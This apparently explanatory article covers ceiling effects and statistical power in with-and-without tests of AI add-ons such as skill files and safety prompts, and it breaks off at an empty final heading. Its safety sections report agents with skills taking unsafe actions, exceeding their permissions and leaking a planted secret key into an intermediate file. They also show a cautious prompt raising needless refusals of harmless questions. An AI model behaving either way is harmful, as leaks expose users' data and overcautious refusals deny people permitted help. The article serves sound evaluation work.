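# Measuring the effect of a safety add-on when the base model already scores highly: ceiling effects and statistical power

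## Comparing a model with and without an add-on

A with-and-without test measures what an addition to an AI model contributes. A developer gives the model the same tasks with and without the addition, grades the outputs in the same way and compares the scores. This is a controlled experiment like those in medicine and psychology, and it has a weakness that psychologists know well. If the model already does almost everything right on its own, the addition can barely raise its score.

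Such additions, or add-ons, take several forms. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of job. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps, loads the file when that job comes up. A retrieval source is a collection of documents from which a program picks passages to insert into the prompt. A fine-tune changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. A safety scaffold is software around the model, such as a second model that reads each answer and blocks the dangerous ones. These add-ons differ greatly in cost and in how deeply they change the system, but the same test works for all of them.

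Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills*, a guide for people who write skill files, describes the usual procedure. The developer writes a set of prompts, called items, and gives each one to the model in two arms, one with the add-on and one without. Each attempt, or run, starts from a clean context so that earlier work can't influence it. A grader, which may be a script, another model or a person, then checks the output against a list of assertions. An assertion is a statement that is either true or false of the output, such as "The output file is valid JSON". An arm's pass rate is the share of assertions that pass. The pass rate without the add-on is the baseline, and the difference is the pass rate with the add-on minus the baseline, in percentage points.

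Teams often skip the test run without the add-on (here, an agent skill), according to OpenHands' *How to Evaluate Agent Skills (And Why You Should)*. Success with the skill is then little evidence that the skill helped, because the model might have passed without it. The result also applies only to the model tested, since instructions that help one model may be useless or harmful to another.

Suppose a developer has written an instruction file on how to answer questions about medicines. The test has 8 prompts with 5 assertions each, 40 in all. One assertion might be that the answer gives the maximum daily dose, and another that it tells anyone who has taken too much to seek emergency care. Without the file, the model passes 38 of the 40 assertions, a baseline of 95%. With the file, it passes all 40, a difference of +5 percentage points.

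These numbers have two possible explanations. The model may have had two real gaps that the add-on closed, in which case repeating the test would show the same two failures without the add-on and none with it. Or the two failures may have been bad luck, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt well once and poorly the next time. If the model meets each of those two assertions in only half of its answers, a second run without the add-on would pass both one time in four. The same improvement could therefore appear even if the add-on had no effect.

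A single run per arm is not enough to tell these readings apart. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a research review, attributes variation between runs to the sampling of words, the hardware, the environment in which an agent works and the grading. It criticizes evaluators for often treating models as if they gave one fixed answer. Single runs are still common. When NVIDIA published with-and-without results for its catalogue of skill files in 2026, 85% of the skills with published results had one attempt per task and the rest had two. The company acknowledged that individual scores vary but reported no confidence intervals.

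### Headroom and the ceiling effect

Arithmetic limits what the developer could have found, before any question of luck arises. No pass rate exceeds 100%, so the largest gain a test can register is 100% minus the baseline. This quantity is the headroom. For a baseline of b percent,

−b ≤ difference ≤ 100 − b.

When the base model passes 95% of a test, an add-on can raise the pass rate by at most 5 points but lower it by as much as 95. Such a test is therefore poor at distinguishing between good add-ons, though it is still useful for detecting bad ones. In the medicines test, an add-on that fixes only the two failures raises the pass rate by 5 points, and so does one that also makes the model reliable on much harder questions. An add-on that led the model to refuse every question about medicines could take the pass rate close to zero.

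This loss of information is called a *ceiling effect*, a term from psychological and educational testing, where a test's ceiling is the highest level it can measure. Strokengine's *Ceiling effect*, a page for stroke clinicians, gives the example of a memory test with only five words to recall. A patient who already remembers all five may keep recovering without any change in score. *What Is a Ceiling Effect on an IQ Test?* (Warne, 2026) describes high scorers bunching at the upper limit, which makes the test less precise in the range where people often most want precision. In pharmacology, according to Scribbr's *What Is a Ceiling Effect?*, the term means the dose beyond which more of a painkiller relieves no more pain, which is a limit in the body rather than in the measuring instrument.

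Cohen (1995), in *Experimental Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea of ceiling effects to AI programs. In one example, a panel of judges rated treatment recommendations from Mycin, an early medical program, alongside those of human experts. Mycin and the experts each earned roughly 65% of the available marks, and Cohen took them to be about equally good. A better program could have scored up to about 35 points higher. If both had earned 100%, their equal scores would not have supported that conclusion, because neither could have scored higher even if it was better.

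His other case concerns Phoenix, a simulated system for fighting forest fires. Containing a fire takes 20 hours on average. Noticing the fire, choosing a plan, driving the bulldozers out and cutting the fireline take 19 of those hours, and no scheduler can shorten them. A new scheduling algorithm cuts the total by only 30 minutes, but that is half of the one hour a scheduler could save.

Cohen attributed ceiling effects to the test problems. A program that scores near the maximum has done well on one particular set of problems, and might do considerably worse in a slightly different scenario. Similarly, the 95% baseline in the medicines test reflects the model's performance on eight particular prompts, and a developer who wants more headroom can look for harder ones. Ceilings are difficult to predict, but Cohen noted that a pilot experiment can reveal them. The pilot for an add-on needs little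 extra work, since the developer can test the base model alone before building anything.

### Why a difference can come out near zero

The add-on may have no effect. If a developer tells a model to be polite, and the model would have been polite in every conversation anyway, a measured effect of zero is correct.

The test may also be too easy to show what the add-on does. If a model already answers every question on a test about aspirin and paracetamol correctly, that test will show no improvement from an add-on that halves the model's errors about rare drug interactions.

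The test may also be too noisy to detect a real improvement. Suppose an add-on raises the true pass rate from 80% to 85%, and a developer tests the model with and without it, once each on 40 separate prompts. If the two sets of results vary independently, chance commonly shifts the measured gap by about 8 points in either direction. The model with the add-on would score no higher than the bare model in roughly a third of such tests.

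The difference alone does not show which of these happened. The baseline shows whether the score had room to rise, and the number of items and runs shows how much noise to expect. A result near zero is good evidence that the add-on is useless only if the score had room to rise and the test was precise enough to detect a change. Cohen cautioned that statistical methods are meant to find influences, not to establish their absence, and that failing to demonstrate an influence is much easier than demonstrating one.

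### The vocabulary of chance

Miller (2024) argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that language model evaluations are experiments and that evaluators should analyse them with the ordinary tools of experimental science. Six terms cover most of what an evaluator needs to compare a model with and without an add-on.

The *standard error* of a score is roughly how far the score typically differs from its true value by chance. For a pass rate p on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A pass rate of 80% on 400 items has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

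A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range around the score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so for the same model it runs from about 76% to 84%. The 95% means that about 95 in 100 intervals computed this way contain the true value.

Both formulas rely on large numbers of items and are unreliable near a ceiling. For 38 of 40, the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval extends to 101.8%, above the maximum possible score. For 40 of 40, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that a perfect score on eight prompts leaves no uncertainty. The formula also assumes independent results, but five assertions about the same answer are hardly independent.

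A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the add-on makes no difference. In the medicines test, 38 assertions passed in both arms and so favour neither. The other two are discordant pairs, meaning that one arm passed and the other failed. If the add-on makes no difference and the two pairs are independent, each is equally likely to favour either arm. Both would then favour the same arm half of the time, so the p-value is 0.5. No add-on could have reached a lower p-value against this baseline, because 40 of 40 is the highest possible score.

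By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. That threshold sets the *false-positive rate*, the probability of a significant result when there is no real effect, at about 5%. If a developer tests twenty useless system prompts separately, on average one will produce a significant result, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error on one prompt in fifty and an add-on removes the error completely. In 45% of tests with 40 randomly chosen prompts, the model without the add-on never makes the error, so the add-on has nothing to fix. Even if one fixed error were enough to count as detecting the effect, the power could not exceed 55%.

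The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size can detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Miller gives the example of two models that each answer 198 questions once, with questions ranging from very easy to very hard. The minimum detectable effect is about 13 points, so the test would miss a true gain of 5 points more than 80% of the time. Scores near the ceiling vary less, which lowers the minimum detectable effect, but they also leave less headroom. A test can reliably show an improvement only if its minimum detectable effect is smaller than its headroom, which a developer can check before running the test.

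### These items, or the population they stand for

A "true" score is ambiguous unless we specify which prompts and runs it covers. In this run, the model with the file passed two more assertions on these eight prompts than the model without it. That is an observation and needs no statistics. The claim that the file makes the model more reliable on these eight prompts is a prediction about repeated runs, and the only source of uncertainty is variation between runs. The developer would like to claim that the file makes the model safer when people ask about medicines. That claim covers questions that weren't in the test, so it also depends on which eight prompts the developer happened to use.

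To support wider claims, Miller treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of his paper, calls this population a "question universe" and describes the goal as measuring the skill behind the score separately from the "luck of the draw". Conclusions reached this way should also hold for a new set of questions of similar difficulty.

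Treating the test prompts as a random sample of what patients ask is a strong assumption for a small safety test. Eight prompts that a developer wrote in an afternoon are not a random sample. They are probably tidier than patients' real questions, and the same developer wrote the instruction file. A standard error accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but not for bias in how they were chosen. Eight prompts are also very few. If the model with the instruction file would still fail on one in ten patient questions, it would pass all eight questions in a random sample 43% of the time.

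Some tests are used to measure performance only on their own questions. For example, a hospital might require a model to answer eight specific questions correctly before staff can use it. The hospital would then care about repeated runs on those eight questions and wouldn't need new ones.

The value of a small gain near the ceiling also depends on whether the test items represent a larger set of tasks. Cohen discussed an early case in machine learning, in which sophisticated classification programs such as C4 beat the simplest ones by only two or three points on the commonly used Irvine datasets. Cohen saw two explanations. The datasets might be typical of the world's classification tasks, in which case sophistication really added only two or three points. Or the better programs might be at ceiling, and the gap would widen on harder data. The +5 in the medicines test has the same two possible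 explanations. If patients' questions resemble the eight prompts, no add-on could improve the answers by more than about 5 points. If patients ask harder questions, the model has more room to improve than it had in the test, and the test did not measure the file's effect on those questions.

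## How with-and-without tests are built, and what they find at high baselines

Most with-and-without tests compare the add-on with nothing. In the medicines test, this comparison measures what the developer gains by installing the file, which is useful because the developer is often deciding whether to install it. The comparison does not show what causes the gain. The file makes the prompt longer and draws attention to safety, and either change might make the model more careful, regardless of the file's specific instructions.

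Giving the comparison arm unrelated text of equal length would control for the longer prompt, but even large benchmarks lack this control. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much curated skill files help agents with professional tasks. They acknowledged that some of the gain could come from the extra text, and left comparisons with random or irrelevant text to future work. A third arm, in which the model wrote its own guidance before starting the task, was a partial substitute. The pass rate in that arm was on average 1.3 points lower than with no guidance, while the curated files produced a gain of about 16 points, so extra text on the right subject was evidently not enough to produce that gain.

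This substitute is imperfect, because writing the guidance also takes effort away from the task. In a later version of *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that self-written skills lowered pass rates by 8 to 12 points. They attributed the drop partly to files that the agent never opened and partly to the agent working on the files instead of the task.

A one-line instruction is a more demanding comparator. If the bare model's two failures in the medicines test were a missing maximum dose and missing advice to seek emergency care, one sentence asking for both might fix them. The rest of the file would then have no measured benefit, though the model would still have to read it. Longer files are not reliably more effective. In the first version of SkillsBench, compact skills were associated with gains of 17 points and the most exhaustive ones with a loss of 3 points. The files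 belonged to different tasks, so length may not be the cause, but a developer has good reason to try the short version first.

For an add-on already in use, the natural comparison is with its previous version. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool for writing and testing skill files. The tool includes agents that compare the outputs of two versions, or of a skill and no skill, without knowing which is which. But comparing only versions can make the newer one look like progress even if both make the model worse than it would be alone, so the bare model is worth keeping as a third arm.

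When an agent can choose among many skill files, comparing it with an agent that has none mixes the value of the tested instructions with the effect of having any file to find. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, an NVIDIA testing framework that avoids this by keeping a fixed set of other skills in both arms and withholding only the tested skill from the comparison arm. For a skill about the version-control program git, the other skills cover debugging, logs, configuration and release planning.

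ACES can also test the skill without the other files. If the skill's measured value drops when those files are present, its name and description may not distinguish it well enough from them. In a separate stress test, the average gain stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 as the number of visible skills rose from 1 to 20. At 50 visible skills, the pass rate with the skill fell to 55%, and the average run took 1,290 seconds instead of 258.

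### Keeping the arms otherwise equal

Clean contexts especially protect the baseline. If traces of the add-on reach the bare model, the baseline rises, the difference shrinks, and the developer may mistake contamination for a ceiling effect. An agent might find a skill file that an earlier run left on disk, or remember the file's advice from a previous session. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark design for skill files, therefore treats memory as a separate factor and runs its comparisons with memory off and on. Deployed agents often carry memory from earlier work, so switching it off makes the test cleaner but less like actual use.

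The wording of a test prompt can also give the bare model part of the add-on's content, which shrinks the measured gain. If a prompt in the medicines test asks for the maximum daily dose, the bare model has received one of the file's main instructions. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) introduces SkillAudit, a testing framework that gives the agent only the goal of the task and hides the scoring checklist. Leakage from the test into the file inflates the gain, because a file that contains the answers will look very helpful. Li and colleagues rejected skill files that included filenames, exact commands or expected outputs from their tasks.

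Timing can also affect the result, because companies update hosted models and the software around them, and busy servers can slow an agent until it hits a time limit. If a developer runs the bare model on Monday and the model with the add-on on Friday, the measured difference includes the effect of any change in between. The developer can avoid this by interleaving the arms, which means running each item with and without the add-on close together, in random order, so that a change affects both arms about equally. A drift of one point matters little when the add-on gains 16 points, but at a baseline of 95% it is a fifth of the largest possible gain.

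The rule for unfinished runs can favour one arm even when it applies to both. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) counts a run that times out as a failure, whereas SkillAudit discards the pair if either arm times out or the grader breaks down. SkillAudit has 226 skills with three tasks each, which gives 678 pairs, and 643 of them remained in one set of runs. Skills slowed the agent in those runs from an average of 157 seconds to 165, so discarding timeouts may have removed some cases in which the skill itself caused the failure. Losing about 5% of the pairs matters little when the effect is large, but it could distort an effect of a few points.

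### Checking that the model used the add-on

A system prompt always reaches the model, but the model may not open a skill file, and a retrieval program may return none of the documents the developer added. In those cases, the run with the add-on is effectively a second run of the baseline.

SkillTester, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, handles this with a strict rule: a task earns no credit unless the agent invoked the skill. The rest of the score depends on both arms:

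- If the agent with the skill fails, the task scores 0.
- If it succeeds and the bare agent fails, the task scores 100.
- If both succeed, the task scores between 20 and 100, depending on how much time and text each arm used. Equal cost scores 50.

On a task that both arms pass, a skill that halves both time and the amount of text scores 75, and one that doubles both scores 35. The rule keeps a skill from getting credit for what the model could do anyway, but it also makes the score hard to interpret near a ceiling. If the bare agent already passes everything, a skill that leaves quality, time and the amount of text unchanged scores 50 out of 100. Every failure with the skill scores 0, so the score does not distinguish a skill that makes the agent fail a task it would otherwise pass from one that leaves a hard task unsolved.

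The alternative is to count every run in the arm the tester assigned it to, whether or not the agent opened the file. Medical researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. Patients who never take a prescribed drug still count in the drug group, because patients who take their pills may differ from those who don't. Li and colleagues follow this approach in the later version of SkillsBench and report separately how often agents invoked the skills.

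Dropping the runs in which the agent didn't open the skill would mislead, because the agent decides when to open it. Suppose the medicines file has no effect. The model passes 100% of the assertions on the four easy prompts and 90% on the four hard ones, with or without the file, so both arms score 95%. If the agent opens the file only for the hard prompts, the runs that remain score 90% against 95% for the arm without the file, and the file appears to lower the score by five percentage points.

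An agent can open a skill file without following it. In the first version of SkillsBench, agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, often acknowledged the skill and then solved the task their own way. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) told the agent that relevant skills were available, so that their results would reflect the value of the instructions more than the agent's ability to find them. Users rarely give such hints. *SkillBuffBench* tests these situations separately by comparing results with no skill, a hand-picked skill, and automatic selection from an installed library.

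The most informative report gives the difference over all runs and how often the model opened the file. A difference of zero is stronger evidence that the file has no effect if the model opened it for every prompt than if the model opened it for one prompt in eight. Positive results need the same check. If the model opened the medicines file for only one prompt and the two extra passes came on other prompts, the file did not cause them.

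### Results when the baseline leaves room

SkillsBench measured the effect of skills where baseline scores were far below the ceiling. In its first version, Li and colleagues ran 84 tasks on seven configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Each configuration attempted each task five times per arm. The average pass rate rose from 24.3% without skills to 40.6% with them, and every configuration gained at least 13 points. The headroom was about 76 points, so the ceiling had little influence on the average.

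Pass rates fell with the skill files on 16 of the 84 tasks, by as much as 39 percentage points on a task about merging category trees. The paper suggests that skills may add conflicting guidance or needless complexity to tasks that models already handle well. With only five attempts per arm, some of the smaller declines were probably due to chance.

Room to improve also did not determine how much skills raised the score. Without skills, agents passed 34.2% of attempts on healthcare tasks and 34.4% on software engineering tasks. Skills added 52 points in healthcare and fewer than 5 in software engineering. The paper attributes the difference to training, in which models learn a great deal about programming and much less about specialized clinical procedures. Because the software engineering scores had plenty of room to rise, the small gain is evidence that the skills helped little there.

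The later version covers 87 tasks and 18 configurations, with three attempts per arm. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, though it fell on 13 tasks. The configuration with the highest pass rate without skills (51.5%) gained 16 points, while the one with the lowest (16.0%) gained 4. Across all 18 configurations, baseline and gain were almost uncorrelated (about −0.03, calculated from the published pass rates). At these baselines, the gain apparently depended more on how well a model used the instructions than on how much room it had to improve.

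The rise in the baseline from 24.3% to 33.9% does not measure progress in models alone, because the tasks changed too. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which tests a method for improving skills, cautions against comparing figures across releases. Li and colleagues also rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the arms. This makes the benchmark better at comparing skills, but it means the average gain is likely to overstate what a typical skill does for a typical task.

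Averages also hide differences between models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the 87 tasks on nine configurations. On 32 tasks (37%), the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. Their run records showed that a recommended procedure can become a burden when the agent struggles to carry it out or adapt it.

### How the gain shrinks as the baseline rises

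SkillAudit provides more direct evidence about ceilings. For each of 226 skill files, a language model writes three tasks meant to test abilities that the skill offers and the bare agent lacks. The agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without it, and another model grades both results against the same checklist. SkillAudit repeats this for six configurations, with baselines from 63% to 80%.

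Many tasks were too easy despite that aim. SkillAudit defines a *ceiling scenario* as one in which the bare agent passes every checklist item. In Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, 23.9% of scenarios were at the ceiling with Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.3% with the newer Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6, about half of the scenarios could therefore show harm but not improvement.

The gains followed the same pattern, averaging 25 points for the configuration with the lowest baseline, but 16 and 13 for the two with baselines near 80%. The correlation between baseline and gain was −0.90, though this is based on only six configurations and is partly due to calculating the gain by subtracting the baseline. Still, it is much stronger than the near-zero correlation in SkillsBench, where no baseline was much above 50%.

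For one configuration, GPT-5.4 in Codex, the results can be separated by how well the bare agent did on each scenario:

| Score without the skill | Scenarios | Average gain | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 93 | 64.8 points | 2.2% | 0% |
| 50% to 80% | 166 | 26.9 points | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Above 80% | 384 | 3.4 points | 67.2% | 4.7% |

The overall average gain was 18 points, which describes none of the three groups well. Most scenarios had high baselines and barely changed, while a minority improved greatly.

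This contrast, however, is probably exaggerated. Each arm had only one run, so some scenarios landed in the lowest group because the bare agent had an unlucky run. A second run on those scenarios would have scored higher even without the skill. Likewise, some scenarios in the top group had lucky baseline runs, which makes the skill look less useful there than it is. The headroom limit is real, but a test that sorts scenarios by one run and measures the gain from that same run cannot show exactly how steeply the gain falls as the baseline rises.

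Chance also makes the reports of harm harder to interpret. Skills lowered the score in 3.8% of scenarios with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and in 10.9% with Sonnet 4, the lowest and highest rates among the six configurations. The study suggests that skills interfere more with weaker agents. But weaker agents may also be less consistent, and with one run per arm, an inconsistent agent will often score lower in the run with skills by chance.

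Kevin and colleagues found a similar decline at a lower baseline. Their main analysis of ACES covers 947 paired cases from 58 skills used in production. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.533 without the skill to 0.746 with it. The score improved in 689 cases, stayed the same in 171 and fell in 87. When they kept the Codex harness fixed and changed the model, GPT-5.5 had a much higher baseline than the other models and a smaller measured gain, though its scores with the skill remained high. They presented this comparison as a demonstration of the method, not a general finding about models.

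The ACES score also includes some credit for using the skill. One of its six metrics checks whether the agent read the expected file and ran the expected script, which it can hardly do when the file is absent. That metric rose the most, by 0.33. The average gain drops from 0.21 to 0.18 if we count only whether the answer was accurate and the goal was achieved. The skills still helped, but a composite score like this can show a gain even when the agent's answers were already perfect without the skill.

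### When stronger models gain more

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict this pattern. It tested eight models on 842 tasks, each with a list of requirements for the finished work. A model's *loose* score on a task is the share of requirements it meets, and it passes under *strict* scoring only if it meets all of them.

Under loose scoring, all eight models improved by similar amounts, from 5.1 to 7.4 points. Under strict scoring, the gains differed more. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model, rose 19.2 points, from 21.7% to 40.9%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest, rose 5.8 points, from 6.8% to 12.6%. The paper concludes that strong models are better at turning guidance into complete work.

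Much of the widening follows from the scoring rule. If a task has k requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability pᵏ. When p is high, a small increase in p raises pᵏ a lot. Tasks in an audited sample had about eight requirements each. The skill raised Opus's loose score from 79.8% to 85.7% and Haiku's from 64.3% to 70.0%, nearly the same gain. With eight independent requirements, those loose scores alone would imply strict gains of about 13 points for Opus and 3 for Haiku.

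This calculation is rough because requirements on a real task are not independent, but it shows that strict scores could spread apart even if the skill helped both models equally with each requirement. The skill multiplied each model's strict score by roughly 1.9, so their relative gains were about equal. Shaposhnikov and colleagues, who award partial credit, found a gain of 19.7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 16.2 points for Opus 4.8.

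Strict scoring also creates headroom. On the same tasks, Opus had 20 points of room under loose scoring and 78 under strict scoring. The medicines test would change in the same way. If the two failed assertions belong to different prompts, the bare model answers six of eight prompts perfectly, and its baseline falls from 95% to 75%. The model with the file answers all eight perfectly, so the difference grows from 5 to 25 points. The answers and the amount of evidence are the same, so the larger difference doesn't mean the file works better than the loose score suggested. The stricter score is more useful if a single missing warning makes an answer unacceptable.

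The choice of requirements can also favour the add-on. A model drafted the SkillForgeBench requirements by comparing one run with the skill to one without it and looking for constraints that the skill introduced. Two experts then revised the drafts. This procedure finds requirements that the skill is likely to affect, including some that matter only to someone who wants the work done the skill's way.

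### Safety tests

Many safety tests start near the ceiling because developers have already trained the base model to refuse dangerous requests. A safety score therefore needs a baseline, but two of the frameworks that compare usefulness with and without a skill omit the baseline when they test safety. Wang and colleagues check whether an agent with a skill takes unsafe actions, exceeds its permissions or exposes sensitive data, but they do not run the same probes on the bare agent. SkillAudit also runs its safety probes only with the skill present. Those probes confirmed 23% of the suspected risks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 37% with GPT-5.1 and 53% with GPT-5.4, so the danger depends on the model, but it is less clear how much of it the skills added. A bare agent cannot run a malicious script that comes with a skill, but it might well write a password to a log file.

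Kevin and colleagues planted a fake secret key in material that an agent had to process, then ran the task once with a public skill for handling agent transcripts and once without it as a baseline. Both runs received perfect scores for accuracy and for achieving the goal. A check of the files left behind found the key in an intermediate file, but only in the run with the skill. The agent had removed the key from the final file but missed the earlier copy. One run per arm cannot establish that the skill causes such leaks in general, but the case shows that two runs with perfect scores can differ in safety.

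Add-ons meant to improve safety need a second test set, because they can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a developer tests a cautious system prompt on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless questions that merely sound risky, with one run per arm:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 98.5% | 99.3% | +0.8 points (−0.1 to +1.7) |
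| Refusals of harmless questions | 0.5% | 2.5% | +2.0 points (+0.9 to +3.1) |

These intervals are approximate and treat the arms as independent. The safety gain can be at most 1.5 points, and its interval includes zero. Needless refusals start near the bottom of their scale, so they have much more room to increase, and the increase is easy to detect. A developer who looked only at the harmful requests would see a small improvement and miss the increase in needless refusals.

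The balance in actual use depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the same rates hold, the add-on would prevent 8 unsafe answers and cause about 20,000 more needless refusals per million requests. The number of needless refusals would probably be lower, because ordinary questions sound less risky than the ones in the test. The add-on might still be worthwhile if a single unsafe answer could lead to deaths, but the developer needs both rates to decide.

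A filter that only blocks finished answers can be tested more simply. The developer can save one set of answers from the bare model and run the filter over them, so the model's wording doesn't vary between the two conditions. Blocking an answer can never make it less safe, so the safety score with the filter is at least as high as without it, even if the filter blocks answers at random. Only the harmless questions can show whether the filter distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones.

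### Is the add-on unnecessary, or is the test too easy?

Anthropic advises skill authors to run their tests without the skill when a new model comes out. If the base model starts to pass, its default behaviour may now include the techniques in the skill, in which case the skill still works but is no longer necessary.

This advice applies mainly to what Anthropic calls *capability uplift* skills, which help a model do something it cannot do reliably alone. For example, Claude used to struggle to position text correctly on PDF forms without fillable fields, and one skill helps with this. *Encoded preference* skills describe how a particular team wants its work done, such as which criteria to use when reviewing a confidentiality agreement. A better model may review agreements more skilfully without knowing that team's criteria, so these skills should stay useful for longer.

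A high baseline may also mean that the test is too easy. Shaposhnikov and colleagues wrote about 1,000 tasks based on 500 skills and graded whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it followed the skill's instructions. Opus 4.8 scored 93.3% on achieving the goal without the skill and 97.5% with it. The researchers suggested that their automatically written tasks might not be hard enough to challenge the best models. But they also advised skill authors that a skill can be removed if it makes a negligible difference, because the agent probably already behaves as required.

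The second score shows the risk of acting on that advice too quickly. Opus's score for following instructions rose from 59.8% to 88.0% with the skill. The paper acknowledges that the test's design makes such a gain expected, since the grading criteria come from a file that the bare agent never saw. The gain's value depends on whether anyone needs those instructions followed. A developer who cares only about the finished result could reasonably remove the skill, unless their other software depends on its conventions.

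A test's history helps decide between the two explanations. Suppose an older model failed a set of PDF forms without the skill and passed them with it, and a new model passes the same forms alone. The forms tested something the skill provides, so the new model's success is good evidence that it no longer needs the skill for forms like those. If every model has always passed the test, its results don't show that it can detect the skill's contribution.

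The medicines test has no such history, but the developer could create one by running the eight prompts on an older or smaller model, several times in each arm. If that model also passes nearly everything without the file, the prompts are probably too easy. If it often fails without the file and succeeds with it, the prompts test the file's instructions, and the newer model may simply no longer benefit from them on questions of this kind.

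## Expressing an effect when few failures remain

A developer who believes that a gain is real still has to choose how to express it, and near the ceiling that choice changes how large the gain looks. Suppose an add-on raises the pass rate on 1,000 prompts from 98% to 99%. That is one percentage point, but it also cuts the failures in half, from 20 to 10. With p₀ for the pass rate without the add-on and p₁ for the pass rate with it, five measures are in common use:

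| Measure | Formula | 98% to 99% | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₁ − p₀ | +1 point | How many more outputs in 100 pass? |
| Failure ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 0.5 | What share of the failures remains? |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 2.02 | By what factor do the odds of passing rise? |
| Normalized gain | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | 0.5 | What share of the headroom did the gain fill? |
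| Uses per failure avoided | 1 / (p₁ − p₀) | 100 | How many uses does it take to avoid one failure? |

The odds of passing are the number of passes per failure. Here they rise from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1.

These measures are all forms of either the failure ratio or the difference in failure rates. Normalized gain is 1 minus the failure ratio, and near the ceiling the odds ratio is almost exactly the reciprocal of the failure ratio. Uses per failure avoided, which doctors call the *number needed to treat*, is the reciprocal of the difference. It is useful for weighing costs. If the add-on costs a tenth of a cent per use and avoids one failure per 100 uses, each failure avoided costs ten cents.

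The absolute difference in failure rates and the number of uses per failure avoided both depend heavily on the baseline. If real users ask harder questions and the bare model fails on 10% of them, an add-on that halves the failures avoids one in every 20 uses. The developer has to check whether the add-on would still halve failures on harder questions. The phrase "relative improvement" is ambiguous, because a drop in failures from 2% to 1% is both a relative increase of about 1% in passes and a 50% relative reduction in failures.

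### Normalized gain

Normalized gain, a measure from physics teaching, is a class's average gain in test score divided by the largest gain it could have made. The division adjusts for classes that start with higher scores and so have less room to improve. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, used it to compare 62 introductory mechanics courses, whose 6,542 students took a test of basic concepts before and after the course. The average normalized gain was 0.23 in traditional lecture courses and 0.48 in courses with more active discussion.

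Hake's main argument for the measure was that it barely depended on a class's starting score. The measure's correlation with the first test was +0.02, compared with −0.49 for the raw gain. But class averages on the first test ranged from 18% to 71%, so every class had room to improve by at least 29 points. The survey therefore provides no evidence that the measure works at a baseline of 95%.

Later work also cast doubt on whether normalized gain is independent of the starting score. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared the two measures using scores from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses, and concluded that normalized gain favours groups that start high. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, does not avoid this problem for pass-or-fail results, because their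 standard deviation shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%.

In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues used Hake's formula but also reported the gain in points, because a model that goes from 90% to 95% has the same normalized gain, 0.5, as one that goes from 10% to 55%. They suggested treating a high normalized gain combined with a small gain in points as a sign of a ceiling effect. The odds ratio does distinguish the two cases, since it is 2.1 for the first and 11 for the second. Still, even a small gain in points, such as cutting failures from 10% to 5%, may matter a great deal if each failure is a dangerous answer.

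The bigger problem near the ceiling is instability. In terms of counts, normalized gain is 1 minus the failures with the add-on divided by the failures without it. The bare model in the medicines test failed two assertions, so each failure with the file moves the result by half a unit:

- With no failures, as in the actual test, normalized gain is 1, the highest possible value.
- With one failure it is 0.5.
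- With three it is −0.5.
- If all 40 assertions failed, it would be −19.

Adding prompts narrows the uncertainty in normalized gain, but slowly. With 1,000 prompts per arm, a rise from 50% to 75% gives a normalized gain of 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.56. A rise from 98% to 99% also gives 0.5, but the 95% interval is −0.06 to 0.76. At a baseline of 100%, normalized gain is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

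Nissen and colleagues describe a repair by Marx and Cummings, *normalized change*, which keeps the result between −1 and +1. It still divides gains by the headroom, but divides losses by the starting score. For add-ons near a ceiling, the repair is worse than the original problem. At a baseline of 98%, a one-point gain counts as +0.5 and a one-point loss as −0.01, so an add-on that gained a point on half of its tests and lost a point on the other half would average about +0.24.

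The choice of averaging method can also reverse the sign of ordinary normalized gain. According to *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), Hake's definition calculates the gain from group averages, but many researchers calculate a gain for each student and average those. Both methods give 21.5% in SkillsBench, where baselines are far below the ceiling. But if an add-on raises the pass rate from 50% to 75% on one set of prompts and lowers it from 99% to 98% on an equally large set, the separate gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. The combined pass rate rises from 74.5% to 86.5%, a normalized gain of 0.47.

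### Does the add-on help weak models more?

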